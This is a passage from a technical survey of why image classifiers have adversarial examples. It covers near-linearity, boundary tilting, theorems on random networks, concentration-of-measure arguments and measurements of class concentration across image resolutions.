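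To test whether the pattern holds after training, the group enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks grew with it. Accuracy did not depend on image size.

Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so the images themselves can't explain the growth in vulnerability. A linear classifier could give each of four copies a quarter of the original weight, which would leave both its score and ‖w‖₁ unchanged. Ordinary training evidently does not produce equivalent weights in a network. Adversarial training came closer. The stronger it was, the less vulnerability grew with d, and the growth had almost vanished at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

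These experiments used tiny perturbation budgets. The attacks on enlarged images could change each pixel value by at most 0.08% of its range, which is a fifth of a grey level and about a fortieth of the usual budget of 8/255. A linear approximation is very likely to hold over such a short distance.

In a separate test with a budget of 0.5%, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues penalised either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the gradient during training. To first order, these penalties are equivalent to training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks respectively. Once they had rescaled the penalties, the networks had nearly the same accuracy and vulnerability. The two gradient norms rose and fell together, as they would if the gradient's entries behaved like independent draws from one distribution. So for small perturbations and a fixed image size, the choice of training norm hardly mattered.

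### The objection that the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument leaves out the growth of the score w·x. The attacker's shift grows with the number of dimensions d, but so does the score if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Their ratio then stays constant, and extra dimensions don't make the classifier more vulnerable.

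Tanay and Griffin tested whether increasing the number of dimensions makes a linear classifier easier to attack. They trained one classifier to tell 3s from 7s on the original 28-by-28 MNIST images and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200 with a little noise added. Both misclassified 2.7% of ordinary digits. Raising the error rate to 99% took ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of pixels, gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, or about 40 grey levels for each, so the attack was almost equally visible on images with about fifty times as many dimensions.

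This looks like a contradiction of the √d growth, but the two results concern different weights. Random weights have no relation to the image, so the terms of w·x mostly cancel and the score grows only like √d. A trained linear classifier has weights that resemble the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Its terms add up instead of cancelling, and the score grows like d. With the typical size of a weight held fixed, ‖w‖₁ grows like d and ‖w‖₂ like √d, which gives:

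| Weights | Score | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | grows like √d | shrinks like 1/√d | constant |
| Aligned with the difference between classes | grows like d | constant | grows like √d |

Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the score and the dual norm by the same factor, so the distances do not change. For Tanay and Griffin's classifier, enlarging the images leaves the boundary equally far away in ℓ∞ but multiplies its ℓ2 distance by about seven, although they called the choice of norm a technical point of little practical importance.

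They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In each 100 by 100 pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 or an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 × √5,000 ≈ 35. A person would also find the resulting image ambiguous. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not enough to cause adversarial examples.

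### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed that vulnerability also requires a decision boundary that tilts towards the data. For example, one class might sit at −1 and the other at +1 along a first axis, with neither varying along a second. A boundary perpendicular to the first axis, midway between the classes, is at a distance of 1 from each. If the boundary is tilted about the midpoint by an angle θ, every data point is still classified correctly, but its ℓ2 distance to the boundary falls to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees. Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't reveal the tilt because those data don't vary along the second axis.

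The effect persists even though real images vary at least slightly in most directions. If the data follow a bell curve and the variance along the second axis is a millionth of that along the first, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of points.

Tanay and Griffin found such tilting in linear classifiers that they let overfit. They measured the angle between a classifier's weights and the difference between the class averages. In classifiers that separated 3s from 7s, this angle was about 4 degrees under a heavy penalty on large weights and about 83 degrees under a light one. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. In the lightly penalised classifiers, the weights looked like random noise and the adversarial perturbations were barely visible, much like those that fool deep networks. However, the penalty helped only when the classifier worked directly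 on pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance, a classifier with a test error of 1.5% had adversarial examples at a distance of about 10⁻¹⁸, partly because of rounding errors.

They suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of the same overfitting, but they did not test a deep network. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which counts against this suggestion. Two networks may well tilt along the same low-variance directions, since those are a property of the data, but overfitting alone doesn't explain why they would tilt the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes the related conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, since stronger adversarial training leads to adversarial examples that lie closer to the set of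 natural images.

Near-linearity is a good explanation of how small changes add up, why noise does much less harm than adversarial changes, and why a single gradient step is often enough to fool a network. But it does not by itself put the decision boundary close to the inputs. For that, the classifier must also put much of its weight in directions that have little to do with the classes, and overfitting is only one possible reason it might.

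### Networks with random weights

An untrained network cannot have overfitted, and its weights are unrelated to any class. For a single random weight vector w, the ℓ2 distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂. If each of the d weights has a standard deviation of σ, then |w·x| is typically about σ‖x‖₂ and ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d, so the distance is about ‖x‖₂/√d, which is the root mean square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the distance is about 0.5 at any resolution.

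In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that small ℓ2 perturbations can change the sign of many deep networks' outputs. Their result applies to ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before, and random weights drawn independently from Gaussian distributions. For any given non-zero input x of dimension d, following the gradient over an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖₂/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the output's sign with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

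The theorem covers only ℓ2. The inequality ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ extends it to ℓ∞, but the resulting bound is too weak to be useful. A stronger bound holds if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed and its direction stays nearly constant over the length of the perturbation. The sign step then needs an ℓ∞ budget of order ‖x‖₂/d, which is smaller than the first bound by a factor of √d. For the single random weight vector and a root mean square pixel value of 0.5, this is about 3 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 on an ImageNet image.

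Later proofs relaxed the conditions. According to Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025), Bartlett and colleagues, following work by Bubeck and colleagues (2021), showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example even if the layers don't shrink, as long as their widths don't differ exponentially. Montanari and Wu then removed the condition on width. Daniely extended the results to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. His proof uses isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional spaces, to show that a nearby adversarial example exists, but it doesn't give a way to find one.

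Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied the missing method. In random convolutional networks with smooth activations, a single gradient step of order ‖x‖₂/√d, with d the full input dimension, flips the output with a probability of at least 95%, as long as most entries of the input are not close to zero. The idea of the proof shows what local linearity contributes. With high probability:

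1. The output at x is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x has an ℓ2 norm of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore keeps a norm of at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following it for the full distance changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The argument would fail if the gradient could change direction sharply or shrink to near zero within the ball.

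The convolutional ReLU theorem of 2025 and the 2026 theorem fit photographs poorly, because both require the number of channels (values stored at each position) to grow at least logarithmically with image size, whereas a colour photograph has three channels at any size. More fundamentally, a random network doesn't recognise anything, so flipping its output is not really an error.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks keep part of this behaviour. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, after rescaling each image so that ‖x‖₂/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients are larger on test images than on training images, by a margin that grows like √d. They suggested that a network may return towards its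 initial state away from its training points.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

A perturbation that turns a 3 into a real 7 is not an adversarial example, but a definition based only on distance includes it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates such perturbations from real adversarial examples for linear classifiers. In its setup, a true weight vector w⋆ determines the correct labels, and a trained classifier uses different weights, ŵ. An attack δ is consistent if it changes the classifier's label but not the true score, so that w⋆·δ = 0. This is stricter than preserving the true label, because the true score could change without crossing zero. The count of consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on label-preserving attacks, and ordinary robust error is an upper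 bound.

How far can such an attack shift the classifier's score? Since w⋆·δ = 0, subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from ŵ makes no difference to the shift:

ŵ·δ = (ŵ − μw⋆)·δ ≤ ε‖ŵ − μw⋆‖* for every number μ

The tightest of these limits is the one with the smallest dual norm, and some allowed perturbation attains it. A consistent attack on x therefore exists exactly when

ε · min over μ of ‖ŵ − μw⋆‖* ≥ |ŵ·x|

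This is the earlier distance formula, except that only the part of ŵ that isn't a multiple of w⋆ helps the attacker. In ℓ2, the minimum is ‖ŵ‖₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. In ℓ∞, it is an ℓ1 distance, which also depends on how the weights are spread over the pixels. For the problem with black and white half-images, ŵ is essentially a multiple of w⋆, so the minimum is zero and no consistent attack exists at any budget.

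For inputs drawn from a bell curve with equal variance in every direction and a typical ℓ2 length of 1, the probability that an input has a consistent ℓ2 attack is

2Φ(ε√d · sin θ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A small misalignment goes a long way in high dimensions. At an angle of 8 degrees, half of all inputs have a consistent attack once ε reaches 8.7% of the input's length for d = 3,072, and 1.2% for d = 150,528. The critical ℓ2 budget shrinks like 1/√d relative to the length of the input, just as in the random networks. The critical ℓ∞ budget shrinks like 1/√d relative to the size of a typical entry.

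For the same numerical ε, an ℓ∞ attack is at least as likely to exist as an ℓ2 attack, because the ℓ∞ cube contains the ℓ2 ball. Vilucchio and colleagues found that ℓ2 attacks caused more errors when the budgets were rescaled by dimension, which they attribute to the geometry of the norms. But their rescaling sets the ℓ2 budget to √d times the ℓ∞ budget, and an ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the whole ℓ∞ cube, so the ℓ2 attacks should cause at least as many errors.

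When the variance differs between directions, the attack probability depends on where the misaligned weights lie. Weights in low-variance directions add little to the typical score |ŵ·x|, but an attacker can use them just as effectively to change the score, so they make attacks more likely. This is the boundary tilting effect again, with the attack probability now calculated exactly. Even without overfitting, some inputs always remain vulnerable to consistent attacks, because under the paper's main assumptions the best possible estimate of w⋆ from finite data is still slightly off.

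The last part of the paper studies overparameterisation, or giving a model more parameters than the task needs. The true label depends on d hidden variables, the classifier sees p noisy features computed from them, and the attacker perturbs the hidden variables. When p exceeds d, the classifier can put weight on features that the attacker cannot reach. This should help the classifier, but it may also align less well with the true labelling rule.

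Vilucchio and colleagues found that the effect depends on which errors are counted. Over the range of p that they plotted, with training tuned for robustness, the share of inputs misclassified under a consistent attack fell as p grew. This share includes inputs that were misclassified even without the attack. The share misclassified only because of the attack rose slightly. They proved that both trends reverse for extremely large p in the ℓ2 case. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind of data showed the same qualitative trends, which may help explain why experiments on large networks have disagreed about whether size makes them more or less robust.

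## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

The theorems about random weights depend on how a network is built. A more general argument relies only on the geometry of the space that contains the images. According to this argument, almost every point in a space with thousands of dimensions lies close to the edge of any region of moderate size, so every classifier must have adversarial examples, regardless of its design or training. The theorems behind this argument are sound, but whether they apply to photographs depends on how image classes fill the space and on the norm.

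### How a set grows in high dimensions

Let A be the set of images that a classifier does not label "pig". The ε-expansion of A, written A_ε, is the set of all points within distance ε of A. If a picture of a pig lies in A_ε, an attacker with budget ε can change its label. The share of the space that A_ε covers therefore determines how often attacks can succeed.

On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, expanding the southern hemisphere by 0.05 increases its share of the surface from 50% to 52.5%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same expansion increases it to more than 98%. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in d dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.018 here. Nearly every point is therefore within a few hundredths of the equator, for any choice of poles. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that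 in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that is not tiny.

By a theorem known as an isoperimetric inequality, no set that covers half the sphere expands less than a hemisphere does. Changing the shape of a classifier's regions therefore can't prevent this expansion.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on data whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere it came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points.

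The group then looked for errors by following the gradient, rescaling the point to its original length after every step. This kept every point on the sphere, so each was a legitimate input with an unchanged true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors this way.

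How can errors be so rare and yet so close? A simpler network in the same paper makes this easier to see. It squares the values of its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. This network is perfect exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its coefficients were outside that range. (The text counts 325 wrong ones out of 500, and a figure caption 394.) A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum averages the coefficients and the wrong ones cancel out. An attacker can shift the length onto the few coordinates where they don't. With unlimited training data, the same network found a perfect solution and the adversarial examples disappeared.

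Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for this dataset that holds for any model. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 0.10, and one in ten million gives 0.23. To double that distance again, the error rate would have to fall to around 10⁻²⁵. The group trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and wherever they could measure an error rate, the distances came out close to this limit.

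The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is easy to write for this dataset because it only has to compare the input's length with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses the distances between points to learn a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest sample. Adversarial examples are therefore not inevitable even on this dataset, but if a classifier has a small remaining error rate, almost every point must lie close to an error.

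### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Photographs do not lie on spheres, but photographs with added noise come close. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from an image x at an ℓ2 distance r from a flat decision boundary. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ is added to every pixel value, the component of the noise that points towards the boundary also has a standard deviation of σ. The noisy image crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ), which gives

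r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

This formula does not include the dimension d, but the length of the noise, about σ√d, grows with it. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the image, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. At ImageNet size, a typical noisy copy is about 39 away, and the nearest error is still 0.23 away.

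Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern, because it was more robust to small perturbations but no more robust to noise.

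Individual images can also be less regular than the averages. For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which gives an estimated distance of 0.25 to the nearest image with that label. A targeted attack found one at 0.19. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

For noisy images, the argument doesn't need to assume a flat boundary. By the Gaussian version of the isoperimetric inequality, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) expands more slowly than any other set of the same probability. So for any classifier that gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean image at their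 centre, so applying the result to ordinary photographs still requires the boundary to be roughly flat.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to ℓ∞ in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the inequality guarantees that most noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error in either norm. This guarantee is much weaker in ℓ∞, where a perturbation of 0.23 can change every pixel value by 59 grey levels. An ℓ2 perturbation of the same size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one. The ℓ∞ limit can't be improved, because an error region that depends on a single pixel value attains it. Real networks do worse because their boundaries depend on thousands of pixel values. If the weights follow a bell curve, a flat boundary at an ℓ2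 distance of 0.23 is only about 1.3 grey levels away in ℓ∞, but the geometry of the noise doesn't imply that a network must have such a boundary.

### A proof for every classifier on the sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger kind of result in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, which holds even for classifiers that make no errors. They count any perturbed input that gets a different label as an adversarial example, even if it truly belongs to the new class.

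Suppose the inputs lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Pick a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. Let V_c be the peak density of the class, measured so that a class spread evenly over the sphere has V_c = 1. Distances run along the surface. The proof has four steps:

1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Everything outside R covers at least half the sphere.
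2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of this outside region is at least as large as that of a hemisphere, which covers a share of at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).
3. A point of class c is safe only if it lies in R and more than ε from the outside region. The safe points therefore cover a share of at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d−1)ε²/2).
4. The density of class c is nowhere more than V_c times the even density, so a random member of the class is safe with a probability of at most V_c times that share.

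A random member of class c is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(d−1)ε²/2)

For d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V_c = 1, all but about one in every seven million points are vulnerable. The same result holds in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because a straight line is never longer than the path along the surface, and the ℓ∞ norm is never larger than the ℓ2 norm.

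A distance of ε = 0.1 on the unit sphere is larger than it looks. A CIFAR-10 image with a root mean square pixel value of 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of 27.7. At that scale, 0.1 becomes 2.8, which is over five times the usual ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞ distance of 2.8 would exceed the whole range from black to white.

### The version for the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a second version. If a set covers at least half the cube, its ε-expansion in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ covers at least Φ(√(2π) · ε). The rest of the proof is the same. With U_c for the peak density of the class (again 1 for a class spread evenly over the cube), the probability that a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example is at least

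1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The paper prints exp(−2πε²) here, which is a slip. The standard estimate for the tail of a normal distribution is

1 − Φ(t) ≤ exp(−t²/2) / (t√(2π))

and t = √(2π) · ε turns this into exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The paper's appendix leaves out the ½ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, make the same correction.

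If k of a class's pixel values are always in the upper half of their range and the class is otherwise uniformly distributed, then U_c = 2^k. The table's last column gives the smallest k for which the formula is negative and so guarantees nothing.

| Norm and budget | Guaranteed vulnerable share at U_c = 1 | Largest U_c with any guarantee | Restricted pixel values that remove the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
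| ℓ2, 10 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 2 × 10¹³⁸ | 460 |
| ℓ2, 3.0 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ | 46 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 85% | 7 | 3 |
| ℓ∞, 1 | 99.3% | 145 | 8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | none | none | 0 |

Shafahi and colleagues illustrated their theorem with ε = 10 in ℓ2. On an ImageNet photograph, this budget averages out to under 7 grey levels per pixel value, and the theorem gives a meaningful guarantee there if the classes are spread out. (With the misprinted exponent, the largest allowed U_c would be about 10²⁷⁴ instead of 10¹³⁸.) In ℓ∞, only budgets below 1 make sense, since a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other. Even at 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for a class that restricts 8 of its pixel values, so it guarantees nothing in ℓ∞ for any realistic class.

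The ℓ∞ result is weak, but nobody can prove a stronger one for all classifiers without assuming more about the data. Suppose the images are spread evenly over the cube and the true label depends only on whether the first pixel value is above 0.5. A classifier that reads this one value is perfect, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can change its answer for only 6.3% of images. Here U_c = 2, and the theorem with Φ in place of the tail estimate also gives 6.3%.

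### Are image classes spread out?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so real classes are packed much more tightly than the theorems' conditions allow. Shafahi and colleagues, who raised this point, enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies and proved that the best achievable ℓ2 robustness then grows by a factor of exactly b. The enlargement adds dimensions, but U_c rises just fast enough to cancel their effect. The robustness of adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, but ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew, as in the enlargement experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

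They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which are less concentrated and so have a smaller U_c.

Another way around the problem is to assume that a smooth function generates the images from random Gaussian vectors, which may have far fewer dimensions than the images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used this assumption to prove limits on the robustness of every classifier. Most of the random vectors lie near a boundary, by the Gaussian inequality, and a smooth generator turns a short step between vectors into a small change in the image. Prescott and colleagues point out that such results apply to the generator's images, which may differ from real ones.

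A more direct approach is to measure concentration in the data. If a classifier mislabels a share α of images, an attacker succeeds on every image within the allowed distance of that error region, so the best possible robustness depends on how few images can lie that close to a region of that size. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST using a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the images, and the average image was 6.59 away from it in ℓ2. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A half-space along a direction in which the digits barely vary was 0.084 away, even though it contained only 0.01% of the images. This is another form of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

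Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. They searched the training images for a slowly expanding region and then measured its expansion on test images. For ℓ∞ the region was everything outside a set of boxes, and for ℓ2 it was a union of balls. Prescott and colleagues later searched among half-spaces for ℓ∞. The regions start with about 1% of the images on MNIST and 5% to 6% on CIFAR-10:

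| Data | Norm and budget | Share after expansion, boxes or balls | Share after expansion, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.49 | 5.8% | 5.9% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues found the ℓ2 half-spaces by running Gilmer and colleagues' method for comparison. Only the smaller figure in each row matters, because one slowly expanding region is enough to show that concentration does not force an error rate above that figure. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, concentration forces at most about one extra percentage point of error in either norm.

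Networks do far worse than the best regions found. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2018 had an ordinary error rate of 12.7% and an error rate of 53% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. For a similar ordinary error rate, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that expanded to only 29%, even though they used boxes, which later turned out to be a poor choice. On MNIST, a trained network had an error rate of 10.7% under attack, compared with 1.8% for the best half-space. The network had seemed close to the limit when the best known region, built from boxes, gave 8.3%.

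However, building a classifier that errs only inside such a region would require knowing the correct label of every point outside it.

### When a robust classifier exists

A robust classifier also needs the classes to be far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.74 on MNIST and 0.21 (54 grey levels) on CIFAR-10. After they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, it was 0.18 on a subset of ImageNet and 0.09 on a collection of house numbers. All four distances are more than twice the usual perturbation budget.

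If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of another, then choosing the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust to perturbations shorter than r. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a perturbation shorter than r, it is less than r from its own class and still more than r from the others.

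This rule needs the complete classes, but Yang and colleagues could only measure the images in the datasets. Using the label of the nearest training image instead can give a different answer, because a new photograph of a pig may be far from every pig in the training set. Their measurements also give a weaker guarantee for ℓ2. Images that are 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ are at least 0.21 apart in ℓ2, but half of that is well below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The true ℓ2 distances are probably much larger.

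Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, if a classifier's error rate is at most η under ℓ2 attacks of size ε, then at least one class has at least 1 − η of its images in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−dε), where d is the number of input dimensions. This is because safe images must lie at least ε inside the classifier's region for their class, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all its volume. For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, exp(−dε) is about 10⁻¹³³.

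Small volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the small sets are also at least 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. In one of their examples on the sphere, the first class is packed within 0.1 of a pole and the second is spread over the rest. The first class has infinite peak density, so Shafahi and colleagues' formula doesn't guarantee adversarial examples. A flat boundary 0.1 from the pole keeps about 90% of the first class safe from perturbations of 0.01, and almost all of the second class lies far from the boundary, near the equator.

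Human vision also suggests that image classes meet these conditions, since people label photographs accurately even after small perturbations. But the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that it can be learned from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial problems. One input value always reveals the label, so a linear classifier quickly becomes perfect on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse that value. A robust classifier must use the other d − 1 values, which also determine the label, through an arbitrary rule on the corners of a cube. The cube has 2^(d−1) corners, and a learner can't infer the labels of some from examples of others.

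### The same photographs at several resolutions

Most of these measurements use small images or compare datasets with different content. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which takes d from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten AI image generators made a picture. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression and a denoising filter. This gave 192 networks in all.

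They first measured how tightly the classes are packed. For each class they drew a box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed

λ = −ln(volume) / d

λ grew with the dimension, so the volume shrank faster than the exponential rate that a constant λ would give. As the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels per side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. On VegSeed, the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) fell from 0.45 to 0.05 of the pixel range.

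Part of this growth may come from the method. Each class had only 300 to a few thousand original images, which the group multiplied to at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. Images with 96 pixels per side have 27,648 dimensions, and a sample with barely more images than that will make the narrowest directions look narrower than they are.

Even at the lower values of λ, the cube theorem gives no guarantee for small perturbations. A class in a box of volume exp(−λd) has a peak density of at least exp(λd), so the theorem guarantees nothing until the root mean square change per pixel value reaches about √(λ/π). For the average VegSeed class, this threshold is 0.50 for images with 32 pixels per side and 0.96 for images with 96, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

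Tight packing was not enough to protect the networks at higher resolutions. The group attacked every network with a gradient method in ℓ2 and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, this figure for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. The paper concludes that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension rises.

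That conclusion depends on how one measures ease. The table gives the same results as a typical (root mean square) change per pixel value and as an ℓ2 norm:

| Dataset | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | ℓ2 norm, 64 pixels | ℓ2 norm, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 grey levels | 1.7 grey levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 grey levels | 1.9 grey levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
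| ResynthDB | 2.2 grey levels | 0.45 grey levels | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The larger images are easier to attack if the ℓ2 budget grows with √d, but harder if the budget is fixed. Some individual networks, however, became easier to attack by both measures as the images grew. Fooling an ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.29 at 64 pixels per side, but only 0.16 at 400. The cues that identify an image generator are probably faint, which would make them easy to disturb.

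Targeted attacks, which force a particular wrong label, needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but not much larger. On VegSeed, they needed 3.8 times the mean squared change at 64 pixels per side and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, while on ResynthDB it dropped to 2.3 at 128 pixels and rose to 3.9 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that the extra ℓ2 length for a targeted attack need not grow with dimension if every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube. But the proof assumes that the classes have bounded density, an assumption their own measurements contradict.

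Zhao treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably can't explain adversarial examples in real images by itself, and the measurements support this. Nobody has shown that adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs at the usual perturbation budgets in either norm. Geometry explains why a classifier that makes occasional errors in noise tends to have errors very close by in ℓ2, but not why networks make those errors when people don't, or why high-resolution networks misclassify images after such small changes per pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the explanation lies in the geometry, the data or the networks.

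## Do networks rely on real patterns that people cannot see?

One explanation for adversarial examples is that photographs may contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the labels of new images. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn these patterns along with the visible ones. A small perturbation can reverse the faint patterns, and an attacker who does this changes evidence that was useful on ordinary images.

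### One reliable feature and many weak ones

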